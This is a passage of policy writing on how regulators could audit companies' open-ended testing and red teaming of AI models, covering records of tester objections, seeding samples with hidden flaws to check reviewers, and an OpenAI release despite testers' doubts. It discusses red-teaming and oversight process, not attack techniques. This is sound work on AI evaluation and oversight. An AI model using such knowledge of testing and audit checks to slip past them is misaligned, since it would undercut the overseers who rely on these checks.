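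Even the term "open-ended" can be used evasively. In NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluation, the term describes tests with many possible correct answers, which evaluators often score with a rubric. A company could run essay questions with fixed marking rules and call this open-ended testing without looking for anything unexpected.

An inspector could still audit the records of the search and what the company did with its findings. The records would show who tested, for how long and with what instructions. They would also show every objection a tester raised and who decided what to do about it. METR (2025), in a framework modelled on the EU code, makes open-ended testing part of its evaluation method. An earlier version has separate sections for open-ended red teaming and for integrating the findings, so an inspector could check whether a strange reply found in red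 teaming led to a change when the findings were integrated.

Inspectors can also test the search itself. They can give a random sample of outputs that passed to their own readers, or add a few outputs with unlisted problems to the company's sample and count how many its readers notice. If a harm emerges after release, inspectors can check the records for earlier warnings. In OpenAI's case, they would have found that some testers said the model felt off and that the company released it anyway, which they would not have learned from the test results alone.

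This kind of audit may make testers more cautious about what they write down. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about the flaws they find. A company's lawyers would probably prefer a short list of objections to a long one. The EU code addresses a similar problem by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could extend this to exploratory findings. They could also treat an empty list of objections after hundreds of hours of testing as a reason to look more closely.
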